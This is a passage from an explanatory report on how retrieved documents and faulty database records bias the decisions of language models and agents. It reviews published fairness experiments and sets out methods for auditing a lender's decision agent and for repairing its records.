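Zhao and colleagues tested their linear model on mixes of documents it had not been fitted to. It predicted the bias in 17 of 24 settings, which differed in the language model, the topic and the number of documents. This is good evidence that the relation is approximately linear, but the predictions failed in 29% of settings. The linear model assumes that each document has its own separate effect, which is unlikely to hold when one document contradicts another.

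The researchers also chose mixes for which the line predicted a score of zero. On a second set of political questions, all of these mixes gave less biased answers than ordinary retrieval. This is a weaker test, since answers can be less biased than those from ordinary retrieval and still score far from zero.

#### A worked prediction

In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a linear relation for a single document. They retrained the retriever many times so that each version favoured one group to a different degree, rather than choosing documents from separate collections. They connected these retrievers to six models with 7 billion to 405 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

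Their published figures allow a rough prediction for the smallest Llama model. One task asked it to name a public figure, such as a famous athlete. With the original retriever, the retrieved documents scored −0.25 and the model's answers −0.62. The fitted line reached zero for the answers when the documents scored 0.38. A line through these two points has a slope of 0.62/0.63, or about 0.98:

R = 0.98 × E − 0.37

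For balanced documents, E is 0 and the predicted score is −0.37. If every answer named either a man or a woman, about 69% would name a man. For the answers to name men and women equally often, roughly 69% of the documents would have to be about women. A retriever that returned equal numbers of documents about men and women would leave most of the bias in place.

The same calculation for the other models gives slopes between about 0.8 and 1.1 on gender, but on politics the slopes range from about 0.1 for the larger Gemma model to 0.6 for the smallest Llama and 1.0 for the largest. Each slope is calculated from only two points, but the pattern agrees with the researchers' conclusion that models are more sensitive to documents about gender. They suggest that developers are training models to avoid stereotypes about occupations and pronouns, but not to balance the names of public figures.

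Kim and colleagues also think larger models may follow their documents more closely because they are better at following instructions. The three Llama models fit this idea, but the two Gemma models don't. If the idea is right, today's much more capable models could repeat errors in their records more faithfully than these models did.

### Why retrieval reduced one bias and increased another

Before changing the mix, Zhao and colleagues measured each model without documents and with ordinary retrieval. Adding one document moved the answers in opposite directions on the two topics.

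| Model | Politics, no document | Politics, one document | Gender, no document | Gender, one document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.72 | −0.30 | −0.073 | −0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.80 | −0.32 | −0.255 | −0.791 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.225 (65.5% refused) | −0.32 | 0 (100% refused) | −0.782 (0.9% refused) |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.10 (89% refused) | −0.165 (15.5% refused) | −0.032 (96.8% refused) | −0.673 (14.5% refused) |

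The contrast is clearest in Llama and Qwen, which never refused. Both strongly preferred liberal answers when they had no document, and nearly balanced documents moved them towards the middle. The political collection contained equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements (a score of 0), and the retriever favoured liberal statements only slightly (−0.12).

A weighted average produces almost exactly these scores. If Llama followed the document on 70% of questions and its own preference on the other 30%, its score would be 0.7 × (−0.12) + 0.3 × (−0.72) = −0.30. The same percentages give −0.32 for Qwen. This calculation simplifies the fitted model, but it shows how a fairly neutral document can dilute a strong preference.

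On gender, by contrast, Llama had almost no preference when given no documents, but the collection scored −0.491, meaning that about three-quarters of its biographies were of men. The retriever increased this skew. Its top-ranked document was about a man 90% of the time, a score of −0.8, and Llama's answers had the same score.

In any collection where one group's records tend to match requests slightly better, a retriever that returns only the best match can turn that small, consistent advantage into a large majority. When the retriever returned five documents instead of one, the gender score improved to −0.664 for Llama and −0.482 for Qwen. The longer list probably included more of the women whom the retriever had ranked just below the top.

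These figures also suggest that the constant b in the linear formula differs from the preference a model has without any documents. If Llama's preference of −0.72 on politics were simply added to the effect of the document, its answers would have stayed near −0.72 or become more liberal, since the documents also leaned slightly liberal. Kim and colleagues likewise found that the smallest Llama scored −0.85 on politics without documents, whereas a line through their figures puts the constant at about −0.24. They attribute the difference to factors such as the quality and relevance of the document. A document partly replaces the model's own preference, so testing a model without records is a poor guide to how it will behave with them.

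### What refusals hide

A refusal adds nothing to the score because it favours neither group. Zhao and colleagues warn that a system could get a perfect score of zero by refusing every question. Mistral did this on the gender questions when it had no document.

Gemma's results are more misleading. Its gender score without documents, −0.032, looks almost neutral, but the model answered only 7 of the 220 questions. The score and refusal rate together imply that it chose the man in all seven. The same calculation is possible for each number of documents:

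| Documents | Published score | Questions refused | Men chosen | Women chosen | Score among answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.032 | 96.8% | 7 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.673 | 14.5% | 168 | 20 | −0.79 |
| 2 | −0.486 | 43.2% | 116 | 9 | −0.86 |
| 3 | −0.468 | 48.6% | 108 | 5 | −0.91 |
| 5 | −0.418 | 53.6% | 97 | 5 | −0.90 |

As Gemma was given more documents, its answers favored men more strongly. The published score showed less bias only because Gemma also refused to answer more often.

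On politics, refusals have the opposite effect. Among the questions they answered, all four models became less liberal with retrieval, although the published scores suggest that a document made Mistral and Gemma slightly more liberal. Without documents, Gemma answered just 22 political questions and gave the liberal answer to 21, a score of −0.91 among its answers. With one document, that score was −0.20. Mistral's went from −0.65 to −0.32. The comparison is imperfect, because when a model refuses most questions, the few it answers may be unusual.

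Retrieval sharply reduced refusals, but researchers can only guess at the cause. In *ReFaRAG*, an earlier study with a single document, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues found that Mistral's refusals on political questions fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. They suggest that the model may treat the document as a sign of the user's beliefs and answer in agreement. Alternatively, the document may interfere with the training that taught the model to avoid sensitive questions. The wording of the prompt could also matter. The prompt in the 2026 experiment told the model to answer from the context, so a model with no context had a good reason to decline.

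Passing a case to a person is a decision-making agent's equivalent of a refusal. An agent that did this with nearly all of one group's applications could look unbiased in the few it decided itself but still make that group wait longer for an answer.

### Skewed and cleaned collections

Earlier experiments changed the collection instead of the list of retrieved documents, which is closer to the case of a database that contains errors. Kim and colleagues built a set of 352 documents, half about men and half about women, and a larger political set. They varied the proportions and recorded the answers of the largest Llama model. With the original retriever, the bias of the answers rose linearly with the bias of the collection. This linear relationship did not hold for a retriever that they had retrained very heavily to favour women or conservative views.

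Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, varied the share of biased material in the retrieval collection from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. They tested two Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on three tasks, including BBQ, a standard set of questions about stereotypes. A 20% share of biased material was enough to produce biased answers, and higher shares reduced fairness further.

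The researchers next removed biased material about well-known categories, such as race and gender, but left in the material about others, such as nationality. The remaining biased material still made the models less fair about race and gender. An organisation that corrects only the columns it considers sensitive could run into the same problem.

In the study, even retrieving from collections with no biased material reduced fairness. The models became more confident, gave fewer answers such as "I do not know" and chose a stereotyped answer more often. Many BBQ questions deliberately leave out the information needed to answer them. One might describe two people and ask which did something wrong, with no evidence about either. "I do not know" is then the correct reply, but retrieving accurate documents on related matters may make the model more likely to guess.

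This result suggests that more material of any kind can make a model more likely to answer, which exposes preferences that had not shown up before. The same thing happened with Mistral and Gemma in the later experiments. The result doesn't show that accurate records contain a hidden bias. The preference comes from training, so it is not inherited bias in the strict sense, although it would look the same to the person affected.

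Some studies have tried to determine how much each part of a RAG system contributes to bias. In one set of tests reviewed by Zhao and colleagues, which switched components on and off, the retriever and the language model contributed most. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) examined the components in English, Japanese and Chinese, using questions about gender, race, age and religion. According to Zhao and colleagues, the study found that the retrieval method significantly affects bias in all three languages.

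### Rows from a table

In a 2023 study, *Investigating the Fairness of Large Language Models for Predictions on Tabular Data*, Liu, Gautam and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to classify people from rows of data, for instance by whether they earned a high income. This task is closer to the lender's case than one using documents about philosophers. One version of the prompt included example rows with their correct labels. In another, the researchers flipped every label, so that high earners were labeled as low earners and vice versa.

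Correctly labeled examples reduced the gaps between groups only moderately, and the gaps remained larger than those of conventional models trained on the same data. Flipping the labels reduced the gaps much more but also made the predictions less accurate, so GPT-3.5 was not ignoring the examples. The researchers concluded that much of the bias came from the model's own training and that the flipped labels had partly counteracted it.

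A model that guesses at random treats every group alike, so the smaller gaps are not evidence of fairer treatment. The experiment is better evidence that a model's prior associations compete with the records it is given. A wrong record that agrees with a stereotype has no such competition, while a record that contradicts one may have less effect, even if it is correct. Correcting the lender's table might therefore help group B less than expected if the model already associated B with unpaid debts.

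Hu and colleagues ran a similar test with newer models, including GPT-4o. They used records of American students who took an international reading test in 2009, and asked the models to predict whether a student scored above or below 500. To create unfair records, they changed the results so that girls had high scores and boys had low ones. The model then retrieved some of these records before making a prediction about a new student.

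Of the RAG experiments, this one is the most similar to the faulty payment channel. In both cases, the people are present in the data but their recorded outcomes are wrong, and the errors depend on their group. However, the smallest share of unfair material that Hu and colleagues added was 20%, while the channel made 12% of group B's rows wrong and none of group A's. The student records also contained errors in both directions, and both kinds widened the gap between groups.

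### Records that agents write themselves

Many agents save past exchanges in a long-term memory, which they search when a new request arrives. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prejudice builds up in this memory.

The experiment simulated 100 exchanges between a user and an agent, with six language models and three memory systems. The user's requests were ordinary exam-style problems. A separate model, GPT-5 nano, rewrote a chosen share of them to include a prejudiced remark without changing the problem. In some versions, the user blamed a personal setback on a group's supposed faults. In others, the user expressed patronising concern for the group or presented a stereotype as a statistical fact.

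After each exchange, the system saved both the request and the reply:

memory after exchange t = memory after exchange t − 1, plus (request t, reply t)

At the start and after every 20 exchanges, the researchers paused the simulation and tested the agent on decisions from a new set of 3,776 scenarios. The agent had to give a number between 0 and 100, such as a salary percentile for a job candidate or a rating of someone's trustworthiness as a borrower. Within each scenario, the person's qualifications stayed the same and only one characteristic changed, such as race, age, religion or disability. The researchers measured bias by how much the scores varied between groups, so they didn't have to assume in advance which group the agent would favour.

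Bias increased as the exchanges accumulated. It also spread between subjects, so that remarks about one kind of group affected decisions about another, as nationality had affected race and gender in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. A standing instruction to be fair helped only a little, and its effect faded as the memory grew. Attaching a fairness label to each exchange before saving it worked better, cutting the build-up of bias by more than 50% and its spread between subjects by more than 40%.

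The workplace equivalent of the prejudiced user could be a single employee who adds complaints about certain customers to otherwise routine requests. Once saved, those complaints look like any other part of a customer's or colleague's history. Later users might receive skewed recommendations without seeing the remarks that caused them.

During the study's tests, the agent could read its memory but not add to it, so its own biased decisions never became new records. This restriction makes the cause clearer, but it means the study shows only how prejudice supplied by users accumulates, not whether an agent would reinforce its own mistakes, as the forecasting program did in simulations with police data. A working agent that saves its decisions could therefore behave worse than the one tested.

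### From documents to live tables

None of these experiments measured decisions made from an organisation's live tables. The closest is *Stochastic Retrieval for Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Clinical RAG* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2026), which concerns systems that help doctors by retrieving the records of similar past patients. Lunardi and colleagues note that clinical collections are often unbalanced, which leads such systems to overlook kinds of case that are rare in the collection. A patient from a small group may then be compared mainly with people from a larger one.

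How closely a model follows a record also depends on the type of question. Zhao and colleagues chose questions on which either answer was acceptable, so a document could determine the answer without opposing evidence. A loan application, by contrast, contains facts about the applicant that may outweigh a past case file. The high slopes on gender therefore show how models behave when they have little other evidence, and the effect could be smaller in a real decision.

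The approval gap could also be larger, because many business decisions involve a cutoff. Suppose the lender's agent reads one randomly chosen past file from the applicant's group and approves the loan if that file shows repayment. It would approve 80% of applicants from A and 68% from B, which reproduces the 12-point error in the table. If it followed the file only half the time and otherwise treated everyone alike, the gap would be 6 points. If it instead read ten files and required at least eight repaid loans, as in the earlier example, the same 12-point error would produce a gap of about 35 points (68% of A approved, against 33% of B). A straight line fitted to forced choices between two answers would not predict this jump.

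When an agent queries the database for an average, the model has even less influence on the result. It receives a single figure instead of an ordered list of documents, and the lender's 75% rule does not let it weigh that figure against anything else. An agent that applies the rule correctly will pass on the error in full, even if retrieved documents have little effect on its answers in a laboratory test.

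## How can an agent that uses a database be audited?

An auditor of the lender's agent must determine whether its decisions differ between groups and whether the records cause the difference. The cause is harder to establish, because a refusal caused by repayments missing from the records looks the same as one caused by a prejudiced model or a careless query. A full audit has four steps: profile the tables by group, log and replay the agent's work, change one input at a time, and compare the decisions with facts gathered outside the database. Researchers have tried most of these techniques separately, mainly in the laboratory. None of the studies below applied all four to a live database.

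### Profile the tables and replay the agent

The auditor starts with the tables the agent can read. For each column, a few queries show how many rows each group has, how many values are blank, how old the entries are and what share of outcomes are favourable. It helps to split these counts further by source, such as a branch or a payment channel. In the lender's table, this would show a repayment rate of 68% for group B against 80% for group A, and a payment channel that nobody in A uses. Together these findings suggest which records to check first, though neither proves a fault.

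The next step is to log the request, every query, the rows that came back, the full text the model received and the decision. The auditor also needs a frozen copy of the database, because live records can change between runs. The log shows whether the agent searched the same tables and applied the same filters for applicants from both groups. Counting the rows by group before and after each join or filter shows how many that step removed from each group.

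Replaying the log can then locate a bias. Morla and colleagues define the disparity at one component of an agent as the change that appears when an auditor alters only the group signal entering that component and runs it again:

Δ_c = average over all cases of δ(a_g, a_g0)

Here a_g is the agent's action when the signal indicates group g, and a_g0 is its action for a reference group. The function δ measures how the two actions differ, either in the decision or in the scores. The same approach works for records. An auditor could test the model alone by giving it a stored query result with the applicant's name changed, or test how the records affect a query's result by running a stored query on an altered table.

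One replay is not enough, because identical inputs don't always produce identical outputs. Morla and colleagues sent a model three identical requests at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, and got two different actions. Totals can also hide changes in who benefits. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) compared résumé screening by a single model call with screening by two agents that exchanged messages. With cutoffs that passed similar numbers of borderline applications, GPT-5.5 consistently passed 43 under one procedure and 36 under the other, but only 24 applications were on both lists. The study did not examine demographic groups, but a fairness audit that compared only approval rates could miss similar changes, so auditors need to compare replayed decisions case by case.

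### Change the person or change the records

In most published audits, the auditor submits the same application twice, with a different name or stated gender, and measures how often the decision changes (the counterfactual flip rate). The auditor does not change the database records.

This test misses the lost repayments if the agent reads only the applicant's own history. If the agent looks up the repayment rate for the applicant's group, changing the group from B to A replaces 68% with 80% and turns a refusal into an approval. The auditor then knows that the group affects the decision, but not why, because a biased model with perfect records could produce the same change.

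To isolate inherited bias, the auditor has to keep the applicant fixed and change the records. Suppose the auditor restores the 120 lost repayments in a copy of the lender's table and resubmits the same applicant from group B. The query now returns 80%, and the agent approves the loan. The applicant, the model and the approval rule haven't changed, so the records must have caused the refusal.

Using both interventions together separates inherited bias from other kinds. Take the version of the agent that reads ten past files from the applicant's group and approves if at least eight show a repaid loan. Suppose this time that the model is also slightly prejudiced against B. The auditor submits one set of applications under each group label, first with the records as found and then with corrected records:

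| | Labelled A | Labelled B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved with records as found | 68% | 28% | 40 points |
| Approved with corrected records | 68% | 61% | 7 points |

inherited part = gap with records as found − gap with corrected records = 33 points

The remaining seven points come from the model or its queries, since the applications are identical and the records no longer favour either group.

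An auditor who doesn't know the correct records can instead add an error to a copy of the table. Deleting 15% of group A's repayments, for example, shows how strongly the agent passes on that kind of error, but not whether the real table contains one. Varying the size of the error shows when the agent's decisions change. Under the lender's 75% rule, everyone in group A would keep getting loans until more than 6.25% of repayments were deleted, and then nobody would. The laboratory studies that changed the mix of documents a model retrieved, or flipped the labels on its examples, also used this kind of intervention.

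The auditor can rerun the agent's old queries on the changed records or let the agent write new ones. Rerunning old queries gives a cleaner comparison, but letting the agent write new ones is closer to real use, because an agent that sees an unusual figure might investigate further.

### Compare the decisions with what happened

Correcting the records requires a source outside the database. For the lender, that could be borrowers' bank statements or the payment company's own ledger. The auditor needs to check only a sample. If the auditor checked 100 of the 320 people in group B recorded as not having repaid, about 37 or 38 should have actually repaid, with a standard error of about five. In a sample of the same size from group A, no one would have repaid. The auditor should also check some people recorded as having repaid, in case some of them did not. The staff checking the records should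 not know what the agent decided.

*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) shows why outside evidence matters. It trained a language model to imitate recorded decisions from France about how urgently emergency patients needed care, then changed the patients' recorded sex and measured how the model's decisions changed. The decisions differed consistently by sex, but the paper cautions that this result describes documented decisions, not care at the bedside. To draw conclusions about care, researchers would need to have clinicians triage the patients again without seeing the original decision, review medical charts, or compare the decisions with patients' outcomes.

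### When the database does not record the group

Every comparison described so far requires knowing who belongs to which group. American lenders generally may not collect an applicant's race for loans other than mortgages (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). An auditor can ask a sample of customers to state their race, or estimate it from names and addresses.

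The standard method of estimation is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census figures on surnames with figures on where each racial group lives:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / (sum over all groups r′ of P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′))

P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of that group who live in area g. Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 70% to group A, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 2% of everyone in B and 0.5% of everyone in A. Multiplying the shares gives 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 for B and 0.7 × 0.005 = 0.0035 for A, so the probability that the applicant belongs to B is 0.006/(0.006 + 0.0035), or 63%. A variant of the method also uses first names.

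The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live, but Xin and colleagues point out that relatives who share a surname often live near each other. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census undercounts minority groups and leaves many of their less common surnames out of its surname files. An audit meant to find faulty records can therefore inherit errors from the census. *STRATA* (2025) reports that studies often put the accuracy of BISG for individuals in the low to middle 80% range, and that the method often misclassifies members of racial minorities who live in affluent areas as white.

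#### Why guesses about race distort the gap

Auditors often assign each person to the most likely group, which discards the uncertainty. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) tested this method on Florida's voter file, where voters state their own race. Assigning everyone to the most likely race overstated the white share of voters by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities across voters understated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

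The same shortcut shrinks measured gaps between groups. For two groups living in the same area, Chasalow and colleagues show that:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of A labels that are wrong − share of B labels that are wrong)

Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants in group A and 55% in group B, but 15% of the applicants labelled A belong to B and 25% of those labelled B belong to A. The measured approval rates are then 76.25% and 61.25%, so a 25-point gap appears to be 15 points. The measured impact ratio rises from 0.69 to just over 0.80, enough to pass the four-fifths rule.

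This result holds only if, within each racial group and area, the outcome is unrelated to a person's name. When errors depend on circumstances that also affect the outcome, the measured gap can grow instead. For example, if BISG labels affluent Black applicants as white, the people it still labels Black will be poorer on average than Black applicants as a whole, and a lender may refuse them more often. Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters' stated race to car insurance premiums in their postcodes, and found that estimated gaps could be too small or too large. *STRATA* cites research on small-business lending in which such errors changed the measured approval gap by up to 43%.

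Keeping the probabilities is usually better. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system that does this and never assigns anyone to a race, partly to protect privacy. But probabilities alone don't remove errors that are correlated with the outcome. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) presents a correction that reduced the error by up to 84% in estimates of racial differences in party registration. The correction assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, location and other recorded characteristics are known.

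That assumption is risky for an agent that reads names. The outcome could depend on the surname itself, either because the model responds differently to surnames within the same racial group or because the database contains more matching errors for people with common names.

Asking a language model to guess people's race from their names would not solve the problem either. When Chasalow and colleagues had one generate a list of Asian surnames, it included "Lee", though most Florida voters with that surname are white or Black. Their method uses such lists only as a rough signal and corrects them with data on where groups live. In their tests, it was about as accurate as standard BISG, and it doesn't require a table of surnames by race, which few countries have.

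### AgentFairBench and the problem of noise

An auditor who changes the person does not need to know anyone's real race, because the test can use invented people. *AgentFairBench*, the test by Morla and colleagues that found small effects of applicants' names, works this way. Each profile comes in six versions that differ only in the name, which suggests a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The test covers three domains:

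| Domain | Decision | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Advance the candidate or not | Quality, from 0 to 100 |
| Lending | Approve the loan or not | Interest-rate tier, from 1 to 5 |
| Medical triage | Escalate the case or not | Urgency, from 1 to 5 |

The researchers also varied how much the model had to do before deciding. In the simplest condition it decided directly. In others it first reasoned step by step, acted out a discussion between an advocate and a sceptical reviewer, or was allowed to request one more piece of information. A control condition added instructions as long as the reasoning prompt but did not ask the model to reason. The tests produced 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from three of Anthropic's models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B.

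For decisions, the main measure is the flip rate between each group and white men. For scores, it is the average spread:

score spread = average over profiles of (highest score among the six versions − lowest score among the six versions)

Results would vary somewhat across groups even if names had no effect, because a model's answers vary from run to run. The researchers' first draft estimated this noise by running the same profile twice and taking the difference. The spread across six groups was about 2.4 times that difference, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity. But the ratio was almost entirely an artefact of comparing six results with two, since six results usually span a wider range than two even when only noise separates them.

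Dice show why. Two fair dice differ by about 1.9 on average, but the highest and lowest of six fair dice differ by about 4.1. No die is biased, but six throws give more chances of an extreme result. For scores that follow a normal distribution, the expected range is 1.128 standard deviations for two draws and 2.534 for six, so the ratio is:

2.534 / 1.128 = 2.25

Decisions have the same problem. If a model approved 10% of applicants at random and ignored their names, two versions of a profile would get different decisions 18% of the time, but six versions would get a mix of approvals and rejections 47% of the time. An auditor should therefore compare the spread across six groups with the spread across six runs of the same profile. When Morla and colleagues made this change, the number of results that exceeded the noise fell from 32 of 40 to 10. Most of those 10 came from cases where the model's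 answers hardly varied, which makes the ratio of the two spreads unreliable.

#### What the test found

A large spread can occur without bias against any particular group if a different group comes last each time. The researchers therefore also tested whether the groups kept the same order across profiles. They shuffled the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled averages differed as much as the real ones.

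Of 34 combinations of model, domain and condition, four showed a consistent difference between groups after correction for multiple tests. These were the hiring results from Sonnet, Fable and Llama in which white men's names scored lowest. The highest and lowest groups differed by only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one of the four, Sonnet advanced 50% of candidates with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, an impact ratio of 0.77. Two other combinations had spreads clearly larger than the noise but no consistent order.

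The direction is less certain than these four results suggest. In a combination that just missed significance, names suggesting Black men scored lowest, by 4.5 points. Each group had only five first names, and names carry other signals. When the researchers asked two models about the names, the models rated people with the Hispanic names as foreign-born in 70% and 100% of ratings, so an effect of those names might reflect immigration rather than ethnicity.

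The gaps did not grow steadily as the conditions required more work from the model. The test could reliably detect a large effect but would often miss a moderate one. For a future test, the researchers recommend 36 profiles per domain with three runs each. Most of their current hiring results come from 24 profiles with two runs each.

*AgentFairBench* does not test for inherited bias. It omits a planned condition in which the model would receive retrieved material, so that the source of the material would not complicate the other comparisons. In another condition, the model could request more information, but no tool ran and the model received nothing back before it decided. A future version could return real query results and change the database table while holding the profile fixed.

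### Realistic conditions and borderline cases

Simple test prompts can miss biases that appear in use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to screen résumés that differed in the candidate's apparent race or gender. With a simple prompt and an instruction to avoid bias, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%. The gaps favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. For Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the racial gap grew from 2% to 11%.

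The effect was hard to predict. Given a description of Meta's culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6% to 9% when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning removed the gaps, and adding the top-10% instruction brought them back. Removing the company's language about diversity made little difference. Newer models have replaced these, but auditors should still test the agent with the prompts, company documents and tools that it uses at work.

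Reading the model's explanations would not have revealed the problem. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but race and gender never appeared in its reasoning. Deleting names does not fully solve the problem either. When the researchers replaced names with membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college or a mostly white one, the models again favoured candidates linked to the Black colleges. Operational databases contain many similar details, such as schools, addresses and past employers.

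An audit also needs cases that could go either way. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had models play a professor who receives requests for papers, data or a CV. In a pilot, every model approved every request, so the results could not show any preference between countries. When the models could help only one of two people, the three large models favoured requesters from poorer countries, and the two small ones favoured those from richer regions. *AgentFairBench* had a similar problem in lending, where Haiku approved 94% of the applications designed to be borderline, while Llama approved 56%. An auditor of the lender's agent would learn most from applicants near the 75% threshold.

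### A triage audit with real patient records

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five language models on real medical records of 9,368 cases from a Boston hospital's emergency department. The models rated each patient's urgency on a five-level scale. The cases included age, vital signs, the main complaint and medications, and the researchers added invented first names. For 9,346 cases, they also made a version with the patient's gender and name changed. With four prompts, this produced 374,275 evaluations.

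| Model | Flip rate, ordinary prompt | Flip rate without name, age or gender | Woman rated less urgent ÷ man rated less urgent, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Noise could explain nearly all the flips for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, although the researchers treat any flip rate above 5% as more than random variation. They ran Gemini twice on 499 identical cases and found only two changes, or 0.4%, but they did not repeat this check for the other models. The middle column of the table suggests that those models are much less stable. Removing the name, age and gender should make the two versions of a case identical, so any flips that remain are probably noise. However, the shorter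 prompt may itself make a model less consistent.

The direction of the flips is better evidence, because random variation should affect men and women equally. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as it rated the man as less urgent. Flips against the woman outnumbered flips against the man by about 4.4% of all pairs. In chest pain cases, 91 flips went against the woman and 10 against the man.

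The researchers also replaced names with others of the same gender, which flipped 9.9% of DeepSeek's decisions, almost as many as changing both name and gender. But these flips favoured neither direction. An audit should therefore include a neutral change like this to measure how much the model reacts to any new wording.

Young and Matthews compared the ratings with whether the hospital had admitted each patient. Among patients DeepSeek rated at the same level, admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. A check of group outcomes alone would have missed the pattern in the paired cases. Admission is also an imperfect ground truth, since it is another decision by hospital staff and may itself be biased.

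*EQUITRIAGE* used real records and changed only the person described in them. If nurses had described women's symptoms less fully, both versions of a case would have contained the same gaps, and the flip rate could not have revealed them. The written cases also left out much of what a triage nurse sees, such as a patient's breathing, appearance and ability to walk. The results therefore show how models rate text, not how they would perform in an emergency department.

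### Test the whole system

Some organisations divide a decision among several agents. Two studies suggest that such a system may be unfair even if each agent seems fair when tested on its own.

Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, had groups of three models discuss whether a person earned more than $50,000 or was a bad credit risk. They built 20 such systems from ten models, and measured bias as the difference in accuracy between men and women. These are three of the systems that estimated income:

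| Models | Gap for each model alone | Gap for the system, under two forms of discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8 and 11.5 points | 13.3 and 13.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8 and 10.9 points | 9.2 and 7.7 points |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8 and 8.0 points | 8.0 and 9.9 points |

Discussion usually reduced the accuracy gap slightly. In the income task, moving from a single model to a system reduced the gap by a median of 3%, but in the worst 5% of comparisons the gap grew by at least 38%. On some other measures, the gap grew as much as tenfold.

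The income test used only 488 people. If about two-thirds were men, as in the full dataset, each gap has a standard error of roughly 3.5 points. Comparisons between systems are more precise because all of them judged the same people, but differences of two or three points could still be chance. Also, when the original gap is close to zero, a small change can produce a tenfold increase. The study gives good reason to test complete systems, but weaker evidence about how often discussion makes bias much worse.

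Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced a known bias. Their system predicted whether students would fail a mathematics course. One agent explained patterns in the data, another made a prediction, and a conventional statistical model made its own. If the two predictions agreed, the system used the statistical model's figure, and if not, a third agent acted as judge. The researchers secretly told one or more agents to favour female students in borderline cases, and measured the effect as:

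bias strength = (fall in the predicted failure rate of the favoured group) + (rise in the predicted failure rate of the other group)

| Model used for the agents | Sum of the effects when one agent at a time was biased | Effect when all three were biased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

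Wu and colleagues conclude that interactions between agents amplify bias beyond the sum of the separate effects. Their figures clearly support this only for Gemini-3. GPT-5.4's increase is within the margins of error, and for the other three models the combined effect was smaller than the sum. The safer conclusion is that adding up the results of separate tests gives a poor estimate of the combined bias, which can be too high or too low.

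With Gemini-3, biasing the judge alone had almost no effect (0.008), possibly because the judge decided only the cases where the two predictions disagreed. Biasing the other agents as well may have created more disagreements for the biased judge to decide. An auditor who tested the judge alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

Faulty records could affect several agents similarly. If one of the lender's agents calculates repayment rates, another reads past files and a third settles disagreements, the same missing repayments could push all three towards refusing group B. The size of this effect is unknown because Wu and colleagues used biased instructions rather than biased records. An auditor can measure it by running the whole system on the original table and on a corrected copy. If the results differ, the auditor can replay individual agents to find where the difference enters.

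## Can the records be repaired?

The organisation can try to repair the records once an audit has traced unequal decisions to them. Each kind of repair fixes only certain faults and can make others worse. Most of the evidence on repairs comes from models that researchers trained on a repaired copy of a dataset, not from agents that query a live database.

| Fault in the records | Repair that can fix it | What the repair needs |
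|---|---|---|
| Too few people from a group | Collect more records | Access to people the organisation has not dealt with |
| The right people in the wrong proportions | Reweight or resample | Each group's true share of the population |
| Blank fields | Fill them in, or mark them as unknown | Knowledge of why they are blank |
| Wrong outcomes | Correct the outcomes | Outside evidence, or at least the rate of error |
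| Accurate records of unfair past decisions | Repair a copy before training a model on it | A judgement about which influences on the decision were legitimate |

### More records or more weight

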